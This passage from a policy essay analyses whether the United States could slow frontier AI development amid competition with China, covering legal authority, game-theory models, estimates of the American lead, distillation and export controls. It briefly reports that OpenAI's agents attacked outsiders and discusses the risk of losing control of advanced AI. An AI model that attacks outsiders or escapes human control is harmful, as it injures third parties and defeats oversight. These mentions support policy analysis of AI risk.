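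Emergency economic powers are a worse fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and it covers property in which foreigners have an interest. An American company training a model in Texas for American customers seems well outside it. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), ruling 6–3 that it doesn't let the president impose tariffs.

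Export controls have already worked faster than any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, an order barred people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led the company to take them offline. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also legally count as exporting it. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a broad order could disrupt development as well as sales. Export rules are also exempt from the usual public comment period, which the critic says would add one to two years to any new regulation.

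Export law controls who gets access to a technology. It doesn't obviously let officials tell American citizens how large a model they can train for use in the United States. If the government used export law to order such a limit, it would be using control over access as a pretext for limiting capability, and a company could challenge the order on that ground.

Another commenter thinks the legal details matter less in a real emergency. The commenter argues that the executive branch had already pressured Anthropic and OpenAI that year without clear authority, and that Congress can pass a bill within days of a disaster, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That may be right about the first few weeks. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court made him return them within two months because no law authorized the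 seizure.

The AI Futures Project is therefore probably right that the government could interrupt the race at short notice, and its critics are probably right that the government couldn't control the pace for long without Congress. An order of doubtful legality might still hold back the developers that want a slowdown, since they have little reason to fight it. But a developer that would rather race is the most likely to sue, and it is also the one the others most need the government to restrain.

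## Why might a rival state's race undo the rules at home?

Suppose Congress gave officials clear power to slow every American developer. Officials would still have to be willing to use it, and they might not be if they thought China would race ahead. The case that restraint among firms depends completely on rival states has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers restrain themselves only if a government binds them.
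2. A government binds its developers only if it doesn't expect to lose by it.
3. A government expects to lose if rival states don't bind their own developers.
4. Developers' restraint therefore depends on rival states.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a premise that is false.

### Who makes this argument?

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by government decree, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI is too valuable to them and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. But he thought democracies could gain a few years to build AI more carefully by denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment. A common legal framework could then govern the race among the democracies' own companies. In his version, restraint at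 home depends more on a sufficient lead than on China's consent.

American officials were blunter in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He added at the same event that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to the same newspaper's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

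Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. But in a second interview the same day, he wanted strict regulation to keep AI under control, as long as it didn't stifle innovation, according to Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar* (2026). Two days later, he said companies that wanted to slow down could do so without the government telling them to, according to insider.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). Johnson therefore accepts that China limits what a government can do, but thinks companies can restrain themselves without government.

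Bessent expresses fear when he says the United States can't pause because China won't. Trump also expressed temptation. He and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said on 29 September that he hadn't wanted to cooperate much: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A leader who thinks this way might keep racing even if China offered to slow down, so a rival's restraint could be necessary for restraint at home but not enough to produce it.

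The two governments had agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI. In November, Bessent said they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

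### The referee also competes

A government can enforce rules impartially between two domestic developers because it has no obvious reason to care which of them wins. But the same government is competing with China, and it relies on its strongest developers to do so. It will therefore hesitate to impose a penalty that would take one of them out of the race.

Bessent's job combines the two roles. He told a House committee in September that the administration sought "the optimal growth rate" for AI by dealing with innovation and security together, and said he was the person managing the relationship with China on AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

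This conflict can weaken a rule before anyone repeals it. In the original game between A and B, an expected penalty of 2.5 points was enough to restrain both. If the developers think there is a 30 per cent chance that officials will excuse a breach to keep up with China, the expected penalty falls to 1.75. That is less than the 2 points a developer gains by racing while the other restrains itself. Officials are also most likely to relent when China is catching up, which is when domestic developers will push hardest for permission to speed up.

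Competition with a rival state can also favour strict rules. A government that wants to stay ahead has a strong reason to make developers protect their models from theft, and it gains nothing if one of its own developers causes a catastrophe. But it will probably enforce security rules more willingly than limits on speed.

### Repeal, relocation and replacement

A rival's laxity can undo a domestic rule already in effect, most directly by leading the government to repeal it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the race with China has been central to American deregulation. Early in his term, Trump revoked President Biden's safety reporting order, and the White House later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race" that called for removing barriers to innovation. Supporters of the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws also invoked China, both in Congress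 and in advertisements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

It's hard to know how much of this China caused. Companies that dislike a rule have an incentive to cite China, and an administration that opposes regulation in general might have revoked Biden's order anyway. The order mostly required reports, so it can't have slowed developers much. If fear of China was enough to end it, a limit on training would be far more vulnerable.

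Developers could also move to countries with looser rules. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes how companies exploit differences between national rules, known as regulatory arbitrage. Governments can reduce it by adopting similar rules, and countries with similar interests may form clubs to do so, but the stakes in AI also push countries towards isolation.

Companies may threaten to leave more often than they actually do. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. In September 2026, Trump warned that data centres could be "forced to go overseas" if local opposition to their construction continued. A strict limit on training could have a similar effect.

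A frontier developer could not leave the United States nearly as easily as a shipowner can register a ship in a country with looser rules. The developer would have to persuade its researchers to move and find enough electricity and advanced chips elsewhere, and the US government controls exports of the best chips. Moving only the data centre would be easier, and could free the developer from a law that covered only data centres on American soil, but not from one that applied to the company wherever it trained its models.

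The third danger is that foreign models replace domestic ones. This could happen most easily with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. According to elbalad.news' *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي* (2026), Bessent worries about Chinese models that have 80 or 90 per cent of the capability of American ones, lack safeguards, and can be bought anywhere in the world. In the earlier example of a developer C outside the law, C's racing could take enough from A and B to make them race again. C could be a Chinese developer, and the US government couldn't simply extend the penalty to it.

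American policy has so far made it easier for Chinese models to replace American ones. The Center for American Progress says the administration created what amounts to a secret licensing system for American frontier models but exempted Chinese open-weight models, after US technology companies resisted action against the Chinese models. If many customers switch, the rules could cover less and less of the AI that people use, even if every American developer obeys them.

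### Do the premises hold?

Developers sometimes restrain themselves even when no government requires it. Anthropic postponed a training run in November without being ordered to. Altman said in September that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". David Sacks told the laboratories to slow down if their models frightened them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability.

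Liability gives a company a selfish reason to be careful, but it has limits. Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders in July, so customers who avoid badly behaved products wouldn't have made OpenAI pay for that harm. A court could, but only afterwards, and a company can't fully compensate victims of a disaster that costs more than everything it owns. Developers will therefore probably accept delays of weeks voluntarily, but it's still plausible that they would need a government to enforce a slowdown long enough for them to lose their place in the race.

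Governments also bind developers without waiting for rivals, partly because some safety duties don't slow development. A forum post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, gives the examples of incident reporting and clearer liability for harm. Stricter security and limits on sharing model weights can even slow foreign developers more than domestic ones. But duties such as incident reporting, like the state laws, do little to slow the leading developers.

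Domestic politics can also outweigh competition with a rival state. In 2026 the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, which is almost the opposite of what one would expect if regulation at home depended on restraint abroad. State legislators have passed safety laws without any promise of restraint from China. A serious accident could make voters worry more about another accident than about China's progress.

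China's leaders also have domestic reasons to worry about AI. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably fears a reckless American model more than a Chinese one. That would give Beijing a motive to negotiate, though not necessarily to slow its own companies first.

The remaining premise is that a country loses if its rivals don't restrain themselves, which assumes that a lead is valuable and lasts. Arbel and Tokson object that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly learn what the leader discovers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Abiri cites a measured gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in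 thirteen months.

This evidence could mean that racing to extend a lead achieves little, because the lead will disappear anyway, but it could also mean that a country that slows down might quickly lose a small lead. The argument against racing is most persuasive if being briefly behind does little harm. It is much weaker if AI systems soon improve themselves so fast that a few months' lead becomes permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would be that fast, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and developers would run short of hardware and electricity. They may be right, but a government that saw even a 10 per cent chance of a permanent lead would have reason to worry.

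Abiri also disputes that regulation slows innovation, arguing that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. He cites studies of environmental rules, which generally find small effects on competitiveness. This is a good reply to people who object to any legal duty on developers, but it is less relevant to pacing, because a rule meant to slow capabilities fails if it doesn't slow them.

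Another problem with the premise is that China's choice may depend partly on what the United States does. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that Washington first prove that its rules were equally effective against American companies. This may have been a negotiating tactic, but if it was sincere, binding American developers could make Chinese restraint more likely, and waiting for China to move first would be a mistake.

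### When is it worth acting alone?

A government can expect to lose something by acting alone and still be right to do it. The condition is:

Fall in total chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in chance of losing the lead × cost of losing the lead

Suppose a catastrophe would do a country 100 units of harm. A domestic rule reduces the total chance of one by 5 percentage points, which prevents 5 units of expected harm, but raises the chance of losing the lead by 10 points. If losing the lead would do 40 units of harm, the rule adds only 4 units of expected harm, so the government should act. If it would do 60, the rule adds 6, so the government should not act alone. The added and prevented harm are equal when losing the lead would do 50 units of harm.

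Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies that the harm from losing the lead is near 100, about the same as for a catastrophe. The rule would then have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than it raised the chance of losing the lead. Trump, who called the warnings about AI "a hoax", would presumably put the reduction near zero. No rule with a downside could then pass the test, even if China's response made the downside small. People therefore disagree about acting alone largely because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

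The word "total" matters because a catastrophe could start in either country. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and the two chances are independent. The total is 19 per cent. Even if the United States eliminated its own share, 10 per cent would remain. The benefit of a more realistic rule, which halves the American share to 5 per cent, depends on how China responds:

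| China's response | China's share of risk | Total risk | Fall in total risk | Break-even cost of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 45 |
| Races harder because it sees a chance to overtake | 14% | 18.3% | 0.7 points | 7 |
| Slows because it has less to copy | 6% | 10.7% | 8.3 points | 83 |

The numbers in the table are invented, and the chance of losing the lead rises by 10 points in every case. In reality, it would probably rise more if China raced harder and less if China slowed down, which would further widen the difference between the responses. China's racing can therefore undo most of the benefit of American restraint even if every American developer follows the rules.

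A government can also choose how much restraint to require. A few extra weeks of testing might barely change the chance of losing the lead, so even a small reduction in danger would justify them. In a year's pause, the last few months might add far more risk of losing the lead than the first few, since that is when a rival is most likely to overtake. The government should weigh the safety gained from each additional month against that risk, and end the pause when the gain no longer justifies it. How long the pause should last depends heavily on how far ahead the United States is.

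### A race between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar trade-off when both states choose at the same time. Most of the researchers are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two have ties to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

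Each state either races or pauses, and four parameters determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the winner's advantage.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence falls on both states. A cost of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
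- Technological uncertainty is how far luck, rather than capability, decides the race.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Pausing only slows a state down in the model, so a state that pauses can still win. The model therefore represents a choice between careful and careless development more than a permanent ban.

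Four outcomes are possible. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, each state would pause if it expected the other to, and race otherwise. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The table shows outcomes for different levels of harm from losing control, calculated from the paper's formulas with the maximum winner's advantage and low uncertainty. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

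| Outcome | Cost of losing control if the states are level | Cost of losing control if one is clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

If the states are level, a state's choice to race or pause depends on its rival only when the cost of uncontrolled AI is in the Trust range. Whatever the other does, each state races if the cost is lower and pauses if it is higher. A clear frontrunner should pause even against a racing rival once the cost exceeds 1.4, because it will probably win anyway and would rather not take a 15 per cent risk to do so. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would probably put the cost well above 8.9, and should then favour a pause even without a lead.

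Changes in the other parameters can also move states between outcomes. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the boundaries of the Trust range between evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. Inside the Trust range, better inspections or diplomacy could move both states from racing to pausing without changing any of the four parameters.

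Applying the model to American policy, Sinha argues that Trump and Bessent, in their statements about winning, set the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. He also thinks Amodei describes Subversion in his September essay, since Amodei asks the United States to slow down while export controls keep China behind. Sinha observes that the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

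He is right about the laggard's choice, but chip controls can still make that choice less dangerous. If the frontrunner in the last column pauses and the laggard races, the laggard wins 38 per cent of the time and the chance of losing control is about 5.7 per cent. If the capability gap doubles, the laggard still races, but it wins only 8 per cent of the time and the chance of losing control falls to about 1.1 per cent. Amodei's plan can therefore work in the model even if China never agrees to slow down.

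Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, which would move them towards a pause. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the governments at Bletchley agreed to a declaration but not to a slowdown, and the current US president rejects much of the concern.

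The model's simplifications matter too. Its states choose once, so neither can start cautiously and respond to what the other does. The model leaves out the possibility that the loser later builds its own superintelligence, which could create a second risk of disaster. It treats each country as a single player with a consistent aim, though American policy can change after an election. It also assumes that both players consider losing control equally bad. If Washington rated the harm at 1 and Beijing at 10, or the reverse, the outcome could differ from anything in the table.

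Role-playing exercises drop some of these assumptions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reflects on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which people play governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. Companies usually sided with their own government, so that an American bloc faced a Chinese one. Companies also often emphasized safety to officials while neglecting it internally. Cooperation usually required government intervention, such as nationalization or a public-private partnership, and deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

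These patterns fit the claim that developers need an enforcer, and they suggest that the enforcer soon takes sides. But they come from the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, who also wrote the paper, not from a count of what happened in each session. The game puts its players in a race from the start and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so we can't learn from it whether real governments would choose to race. Players also don't face voters or suffer the consequences of the wars they start. The exercise is more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, such as secret cheating by a company with its government's support, than for estimating how likely failure is.

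## How long could one country hold its developers back alone?

Amodei says US companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. Most estimates put that lead between four and nine months, but they measure different things, and the lead would probably change once American developers slowed down.

### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI, a research group, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate how long Chinese models have taken to match the scores of earlier American ones. The US Commerce Department evaluated a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites that evaluation for its own estimate of the lag. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. The AI Futures Project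 gives its own judgment of the lag.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Index scores and release dates | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Commerce Department, cited by Fist and colleagues | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
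| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Overall judgment of capabilities | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | Autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The lead also depends on when someone measures it, and it would have looked much smaller in July 2026 than in September. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index. By mid-September it was ninth, because American companies had released newer models, according to *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

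Most of these comparisons use public releases, which probably makes the lead look too short, because Chinese developers tend to release their best models sooner after finishing them than Anthropic and OpenAI do. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to correct for this. The figure is one writer's estimate, but it seems right to adjust the lead upward.

### Why a small gap in scores can be many months

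By other measures, the American lead looks almost gone. According to War on the Rocks, Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023. That small a gap in scores is still consistent with a lead of seven months.

On Arena, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the top model were rated 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent would be about 40 points, and the top model would win about 56 per cent of the votes against the other model. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing any votes. Many voters also ask questions that an older model can answer well, so their votes can't show much of the difference between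 the strongest models.

Converting a gap in scores into time requires knowing how fast scores rise. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the same month, scored about 145. The gap is 7.4 points, or 5 per cent. Epoch calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap amounts to a little over six months.

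Even this conversion from points to months is rough, because the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average 8 points behind the best closed models. At the usual rate of progress, that would be a gap of seven months, but measured by date they were only four months behind. A government that wants to know how long it can wait should use the gap in time, while the gap in scores is more useful for judging what a rival could do with its models today.

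### How quickly a rival would draw level

Suppose the lead is seven months and American developers drop to half speed, so that they make six months' worth of progress in a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they gain half a month on the Americans every month and draw level after 14 months. With full speed as 1, the formula is:

Months until the rival draws level = lead ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed)

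If the rival slows to three quarters of full speed because it has less to copy, it gains a quarter of a month each month and needs 28 months to catch up.

| Rival's speed | Leader at three-quarter speed | Leader at half speed | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three quarters | Never | 28 months | 9 months |
| Half | Never | Never | 14 months |

These periods are proportional to the lead. If the country held its developers to half speed while a rival's moved at full speed, the 4-month lead at the bottom of Epoch's range would last 8 months, and the 14-month lead at the top would last 28.

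The time developers gain for safety work is shorter than the time in the table. In 14 months at half speed, they make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven months. If the rival never slows down, which is the case Amodei has in mind, the gain always equals the lead, whether the leader stops completely or slows slightly for years. If the rival slows to three-quarters speed, a leader at half speed takes 28 months to make 14 months' worth of progress and gains 14 months, twice its original lead. The value of acting alone therefore depends at least as much on how the rival responds as on the size of the lead.

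The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up. If the American lead is four to eight months, China would be advancing at between one third and two thirds of its usual speed. Being seven months behind means that the United States had equally good models seven months ago. China would probably need longer than seven months to match today's American models, because it would have no one to follow for the last part.

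The group concludes that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an international agreement could provide years and perhaps decades. It adds that a government that slows its developers can let them speed up again if China is about to take the lead. This is an advantage over a permanent commitment, although a company that has moved its staff and computers to other work may need time to return to full speed.

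### What Chinese developers copy

The rival's response depends on how much of its progress comes from fast-following, meaning copying, buying or stealing what the front-runner has already worked out. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Many companies do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

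Distillation saves a great deal of computing power because it lets a company skip much of the trial and error in reinforcement learning and related techniques. American developers now spend more than half of their computing power on these techniques. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. China denies extracting capabilities from American models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter rules. But the Hindustan Times also reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

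Companies can also follow a rival without access to its model. They can wait until specialized training data becomes cheap, hire people who know how a technique works, or read about it. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

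IFP has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. According to ChinaTalk, it starts from the estimate that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lead Epoch observes.

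Fist and colleagues give slightly different figures. They think a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power supports the present lead of about eight months, and they cite an industry estimate that preventing distillation would add another seven months. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. These figures are close, but they come from a small circle of people using some of the same evidence, so they aren't three separate confirmations.

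If the estimates are roughly right, much of China's speed depends on American speed. In *America First*, mtslive points out that a developer dependent on frontier models may race to keep up with them and still be unable to take the lead when progress on those models slows.

### Limits on computing power

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used this evidence to argue that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than most people assume. The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of Forethought had already described how the country might pace its developers. ChinaTalk examined how this would affect Chinese AI, first if the United States limited what developers may use, such as computing power or AI research assistants, and then if it delayed releases.

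Its main argument about limits is that each further step in capability requires several times as much computing power as the step before. A company that gives up half of its computing power therefore loses much less than half of its lead. IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, and if these are worth 13 months together, each is worth about 3.25 months. The table extends this to larger cuts, assuming that copying always recaptures half of the lead that computing power would produce:

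| Computing power US developers keep for improving models | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Halving the computing power for research shortens the actual lead by only 1.6 months, because rivals gain less from copying when there is less to copy. ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on inputs would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it, looks reasonable for cuts of this size. It looks much less reliable for the AI Futures Project's strictest limits. The bottom row of the table shows the case of a developer that went from 50 per cent of its computing power to 5 per cent, and the lead remaining there is smaller than the error in any of the estimates.

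The calculation also assumes that the cut sets American developers back once, and that they then improve as fast as before. That may be about right if the limit is a fixed percentage of a growing supply of computing power. A limit set at a fixed amount would threaten the American lead more, because China's supply would keep growing while the American supply did not. Even a percentage limit could shrink the lead more over time than the table shows, because fewer experiments today mean fewer discoveries to build on next year.

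### Delayed releases

When American developers wait longer to release finished models, they continue to advance internally while their Chinese rivals wait for something new to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month delay when copying advances Chinese models by about six months. The American models on the market would be six months older than without the delay, but the Chinese models would also be about six months worse.

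Suppose that the public lead is seven months and the true lead, which includes models inside American companies, is nine. The effect of a six-month delay then depends on how much it sets Chinese developers back:

| Setback to Chinese developers | Public lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |

In this example, the public lead can shrink even though the true lead never does. That would hurt American companies if customers left for Chinese models that were nearly as good. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

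However, a delay doesn't slow development itself, so a government worried about AI systems that build their own successors would still need to limit inputs. ChinaTalk suggests combining the two, so that delays recover some of the lead lost through limits on inputs.

### Where the argument could fail

Chinese developers may need American models less than ChinaTalk thinks. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, and DeepSeek has invented techniques that other developers use to run models more cheaply. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has forbidden its AI laboratory to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking difficult. Interconnected argues that large Chinese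 technology companies have enough data of their own and rely on distillation less than start-ups do. Its evidence was that Anthropic had not caught any of them, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges.

The case that China will catch up through efficiency is weaker. A chip shortage gives a company good reason to look for efficiency gains, but, as Epoch's Anson Ho argues, companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find such gains at least as quickly. ChinaTalk adds that American developers can also adopt Chinese discoveries. The 6.5-month lead already reflects Chinese developers' efficiency, so efficiency would shorten it only if their advantage grew.

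Theft is the more serious danger. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files that someone can copy. Stealing the best American model would wipe out the country's whole lead at once, and if a company holds a model back for an extra six months, thieves have six more months to steal something better than anything on sale. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out the intelligence services of a major state. The risk of theft also weakens the case for racing, since China might get a much stronger model soon after an American company built it. If developers used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could end up with a larger lead than if it had raced.

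A country that uses up its lead now may not have it when AI is more dangerous. If the United States used five months of its seven-month lead in 2027, it would have two left for the period when AI can automate most AI research. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project is divided over whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately, although all its members support a moderate trial.

The comparison with savings is only partly right. If the lead comes mainly from having more computing power, it should grow back once American developers return to full speed, as long as they still have more. Waiting is also risky, because officials who plan to slow down later may change their minds or recognize the critical moment only after it has passed. The AI Futures Project also accepts that China would be in a strong position if rapid AI self-improvement came only in the 2030s. By then, any chip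 advantage the United States had saved might have disappeared.

### Could the United States lengthen the lead?

Export controls on chips are the most direct way to gain time. Fist and colleagues estimate that tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them could raise the American advantage in computing power from about 10 times to well over 100 times, which would add several months to the lead. They support the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend controls on one essential kind of chipmaking machine to all of China.

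Export controls take effect slowly and unevenly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they can hold back a whole industry more easily than a single training run, so China can still produce a few competitive models by concentrating its chips on them. RAND also criticizes American officials for taking months to close known gaps in the controls. Officials have since tightened the rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the American lead could reach nine months if restrictions on distillation hurt Chinese developers as well.

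American companies have started to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced such collection by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent.

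These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A model that writes software also has to show its code and the tools it uses, and a rival can learn from these without seeing the model's reasoning. This matters because writing software is the skill in which Chinese models are closest to American ones, and an AI system needs that skill to help build its successor.

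If all of this worked, the lead could become much longer. Anthropic believes that stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Fist and colleagues put the best case at over two years. Both estimates assume that policies that have so far been widely evaded would become effective.

A government can gain time by stopping a rival from copying its developers, or by slowing its developers so that a rival who copies them slows too. The more it does the first, the less it gains from the second, so adding the two gains together would count some of the benefit twice. Suppose copying continues and the lead is 6.5 months. If American developers go to half speed and China slows to three quarters speed because it has less to copy, China draws level in 26 months. Now suppose the United States has already stopped all copying and the lead is 13 months.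 Chinese developers no longer depend on American ones, so they stay at full speed when American developers go to half speed, and China again draws level in 26 months.

### The cost to cooperation

Measures that lengthen the lead could make an agreement with China less likely. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out that chip controls give Chinese officials a reason to build an independent chip supply. In an interview published by Fudan University, a scholar named Cai warns that more American pressure would turn China's effort to catch up with American closed models into a contest built around open models used worldwide. Such models would be much harder to control under any later agreement.

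By contrast, Fist and colleagues expect a longer lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Both effects are plausible. A country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal that stops the leader, but also more reason to suspect that the leader wants to make its advantage permanent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, once one state was clearly ahead, it was no longer true that each would pause if the other did. Chinese officials would probably judge American intentions partly by whether the United States used the time it had gained to slow down.

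A country might never start holding its developers back, even if it has a lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes being told repeatedly in Washington that the country needed stricter export controls and less distillation so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and policymakers seemed to assume that a bigger lead was always better. She argues that people who fear losing to China keep finding new evidence that it is catching up, whatever the benchmarks show, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against slowing down. Officials could answer her by saying how many months ahead the country would have to be before they began to slow down.

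## What happened when a country bound its own firms before others did?

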